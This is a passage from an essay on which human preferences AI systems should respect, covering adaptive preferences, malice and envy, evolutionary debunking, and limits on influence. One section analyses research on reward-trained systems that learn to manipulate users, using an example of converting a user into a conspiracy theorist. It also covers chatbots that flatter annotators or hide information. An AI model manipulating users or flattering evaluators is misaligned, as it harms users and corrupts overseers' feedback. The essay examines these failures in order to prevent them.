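Elster looked at how the preference formed. The fox changed his mind without noticing why, whereas a fox who deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit would have been planning sensibly. Nussbaum replies that people often give up childhood dreams without noticing, too. She looks instead at what the person ends up wanting, and counts an adaptation as a problem only if it leads them to prefer something they shouldn't. Her example is a set of videos an Indian women's organisation made to show women more of their options. She says nobody would think the videos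 had corrected anyone's preferences if they had taught women to hide in the house all day.

Nussbaum's test needs a list of things that people ought to want, and hers includes bodily health. As Begon reports, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that the test would dismiss many disabled people who are happy with their lives as having adapted to something worse, however carefully they had thought about it. The test also risks being circular. Nussbaum hopes to draw up the list by consulting people with reliable preferences, but a person's preferences count as reliable only if that person values what is on the list.

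Another critic, Serene Khader, points out that adapting can be rational. A widow may go hungry because she cares more about feeding her children, or because well-fed children can look after her later. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that members of the public often saw her attitude as both adaptive and rational. This shows that people can call a preference adaptive without thinking the person irrational, though it doesn't prove them right.

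Begon answers these objections by separating two claims that the label "adaptive" conflates: that a preference is a bad guide to the person's own interests, and that it is a bad guide to what the person is owed. The hungry widow may have judged her interests well and still be entitled to as much food as anyone else. When a government distributes food, it can ignore her contentment without telling her that she is wrong about her own life.

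This distinction is useful for AI because it makes the right response depend on the system's job. A personal assistant should help the widow give her food to her children if that's what she wants, but a system that allocates food aid should not treat her low expectations as a sign that she needs less.

The learner also has to check whether the person has adapted at all. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that critics of preference-based measures of well-being have misunderstood what a preference is. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless has shown only that she prefers staying to homelessness. She may still prefer a safe home to both.

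The best test is often to offer the missing option. If a widow who never asks for a doctor accepts a free appointment, her silence didn't mean she wanted no care. An assistant could tell the smoker about a treatment that works better than the ones they tried. If the smoker isn't interested, the assistant should accept that, because it has no evidence that they would be better off with a preference they no longer have. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader similarly proposes that public institutions encourage change by deliberating with the women concerned, in a way that respects their agency.

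### Malice and envy

A well-known argument for adding up everyone's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how AI researchers use a theorem he published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system must prefer whatever everybody prefers. Its utility function then has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

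$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would become should treat each possibility as equally likely.

This sum can favour cruelty. Suppose four students would each gain 3 from seeing a fifth humiliated, and the fifth would lose 10. The total is 12 − 10 = 2, so by this sum the system should arrange the humiliation. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi proposed leaving out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought we care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another. Leaving out the four students' malice changes the total to −10.

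Stuart Russell discussed the same problem for machines in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He was willing to have machines ignore the pleasure that people take in others' suffering, but found envy harder to deal with. Suppose Alice's well-being is $w_A$, Bob's is $w_B$, and Alice minds being worse off than Bob with strength $e$. Her utility is then

$$w_A - e\,(w_B - w_A) = (1+e)\,w_A - e\,w_B$$

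If Alice's envy or pride makes her compare herself with Bob, his well-being lowers her utility, just as it would if she wished him harm. But comparisons with other people affect what many of us want from our jobs, homes and clothes, so a machine that removed all envy and pride would change a large part of what people want.

Harsanyi's rule protects the fifth student from the other four, who may be right about how much they would enjoy the humiliation. If welfare consists of pleasure, the humiliation would even be good for them. A system that ignores their wish should therefore not be described as serving what they really want. It also has no reason to interfere with malice that hurts nobody, such as a taste for novels about revenge.

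Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant might both refuse a direct request to harm someone and try to talk an angry person out of it. The assistant can refuse without any theory about the person who asked. Talking them out of it means appealing to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the person's "better nature", but someone who has deliberately kept up a grudge for twenty years may have no better nature to appeal to on this subject.

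### Envy or a fair complaint?

If the purpose of discounting a preference is to protect others, a system can often ignore the motive behind it. An assistant should refuse to spread a lie about a colleague whether the user hates the colleague or wants the same promotion.

Motive matters more when the same preference would be acceptable for a different reason. Suppose a city uses an AI system to weigh residents' views on building plans. One neighbour opposes an extension because it would block their light, and another opposes it because they can't bear the owners having a bigger house. Harsanyi's rule would count only the first objection, but both neighbours will write that the extension would block their light.

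The system could vary the options, as Stanley and colleagues did with points. If a neighbour still objects to a design that does not affect their light, light was not their only reason. But the other reason could be noise, which a system that considered only light and envy would mistake for envy.

Envy can also be hard to tell from a sense of fairness. Someone who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same work may be envious, unfairly treated, or both. The formula that Stanley and colleagues used subtracts the same amount for being behind either way. A system could ask whether the person also objects when they earn more, but plenty of people with a just complaint never think about those who earn less. A system that used this test to filter out envy would therefore discount the complaints of many people at the bottom and hardly any at the top. It would be safer to ask whether the difference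 in pay is justified, since the answer doesn't depend on why anyone complained.

Another approach is to count only people's preferences about their own lives, which would exclude malicious preferences without a special rule against them. But it would also exclude a parent's concern for a child, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard that kind of concern as part of what the parent values, not as an outside influence.

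### Values that evolution explains

Most parents would save their own child before two strangers' children. Natural selection is an obvious explanation, because parents who felt this way left more descendants. Some philosophers think such explanations undermine the values they explain.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the argument with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill, because it favored values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

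Philosophers have used some of these arguments against narrow targets, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution, and the habit of putting humans before other animals. Others apply to all moral values. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer who, while building an AI system, becomes convinced that evolution has left all our values hopelessly mistaken. She can't just tell the system to follow the true moral theory, because her judgement that it should do so is one of the values in doubt.

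Dale and Saad don't endorse this sweeping argument, and they stress that all such arguments are highly controversial. A common objection is that these arguments would undermine our other beliefs too, since evolution also shaped how we form those. When an argument would overturn most of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject it. The narrow versions are more plausible, but anyone who uses them needs a reason to trust the values they don't challenge. Evolution has influenced nearly everything people care about, so an evolutionary origin can't by itself show which values to discount.

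It also matters whether a preference involves a claim that could be false. Evolution probably explains why people like sweet food, but liking it isn't a factual mistake. The same may be true of morality. If moral facts depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts, and our attitudes needn't be mistaken. The philosopher Sharon Street uses the debunking argument to support this kind of view.

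The debunking argument therefore changes very little for a personal assistant. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning an assistant to its user's preferences if the assistant can affect only that user. They are more worried about systems that could shape humanity's whole future, where an inherited bias towards our own species could do enormous damage. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which rival moral views share influence over what the system does. This would let a debunking argument reduce a value's influence without removing it. They also warn that an AI system might change its own values in response to such an argument, even an unsound one.

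### A system that profits by changing people

Unlike evolution, an AI system can adjust its influence to suit a particular user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, in which case she ends up satisfied but eating badly.

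Carroll and colleagues model such situations with a reward function for the person that can change, partly because of what the system does. In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, giving a score of −100 to being shown them and 10 to being left alone. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to being shown more.

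Suppose the developers train the system to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, where he scores each step as it happens. Over $n$ steps, leaving him alone gives a total of $10n$. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives a score of $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, for a total of $-100 + 100(n-1)$.

| Number of steps | Total from always showing conspiracy theories | Total from leaving Bob alone |
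|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the system scores higher by converting Bob. The training rewards it for manipulating him, so nobody has to program it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but a system that first encountered him after he had become a conspiracy theorist would try to keep him one. This approach can also make people miserable. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

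Using only the person's final judgement is worse, since the system would convert Bob even if it had only one step to do so. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary chatbot training, where annotators judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore gain by flattering them or hiding information. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. It removes the reward for converting Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust later.

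They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system would have to leave him alone.

That sounds right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. A digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat Diana and Bob alike. But many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

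This is the strongest case for looking at where a preference came from, because the system that caused the preference also benefits from it. But causing a preference is not enough to disqualify it, because teachers and therapists also try to change what people want, and people often seek them out for that purpose.

### How much influence is too much?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how they do it. A system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should be able to endorse the outcome afterwards. The system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. Finally, its total influence should stay below a cap:

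$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$. The formula compares the preferences the person is likely to have if the system behaves as planned ($\pi$) with those they would have under a baseline ($\pi_0$), such as minimal intervention. The distance between the two, $d$, is capped at $B$. A further cap limits how far preferences may shift at any one step.

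The endorsement rule wouldn't protect Bob, because Kanwal and Tran test it against the person's preferences at the end, and by then Bob is glad of what happened. The cap could protect him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his interest in conspiracy theories would be 1 out of 10 without the system and 8 with it. That distance of 7 adds up to 21 over three steps, so a cap of 10 would rule out the change. But it would also stop the trainer from raising Diana's interest in exercise from 1 to 8.

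The rule about factual beliefs does separate Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would usually make his beliefs less accurate and exercise wouldn't have that effect on hers. Combining this rule with a cap loose enough for Diana would give the result most people want. The rule can't help when influence changes what people care about without changing their factual beliefs, for example by making them more interested in status or less patient with long books.

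The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is minimal intervention, the reluctant smoker would probably smoke for years more, so helping them quit would count as influence and use up the cap. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate when a person's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, and that intervention may then be needed, but someone has to decide which paths those are. They present their constraints as a starting point and leave the size of the caps open.

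### Norms for a role

These difficulties are one reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms for their role and treat preferences only as evidence. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants and leaving hard choices to the user. It should also let the user's values change without manipulating them, and respect other people.

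They think chatbot developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators who judge whether an answer is harmless apply a standard rather than report what they would personally enjoy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that having the people affected negotiate these norms is more realistic than building one system to satisfy humanity's combined preferences, because no developer has an incentive to serve everyone impartially. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. If negotiations fail, people can each use their own systems as long as those systems don't affect anyone else. Where systems do affect others, developers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree to.

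An assistant that refuses to help anyone harm others mostly avoids having to judge whether preferences are malicious. It doesn't have to find out who is malicious, and it never has to add the four students' enjoyment to a total.

In other cases, the people who set the norms have to decide whether to discount a preference. A rule against manipulation would cover Bob, but somebody still has to decide whether it covers Diana, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. They also worry that if most annotators overlook some forms of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will too. One remedy they mention is to choose annotators from the groups most exposed to harm. For a different case, they mention letting copyright holders veto a story-writing chatbot that most users would enjoy. Both may be good ideas,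 but each requires someone to choose whose preferences get more weight.

Adaptation can distort the negotiation itself. People who have learned to expect little may agree to norms that give them little, as Sen's widows might have done. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement has to be fair, and lean towards requiring terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Judging what is reasonable requires a view about what people are owed, because the norm-setters have to overrule both a widow who accepts a small ration and a widower who rejects a fair one.

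Moving the decision is still an improvement if the norms are public. Residents can read and challenge a rule about building objections, which they can't do with a hidden weight in a reward model that has classed their complaint as envy. A general rule also applies to everyone in the same position, so whoever writes it can't discount one person's wishes merely because they find that person's life hard to understand. The widows would need to help write such rules and be able to revise them after a few years of having enough to eat.
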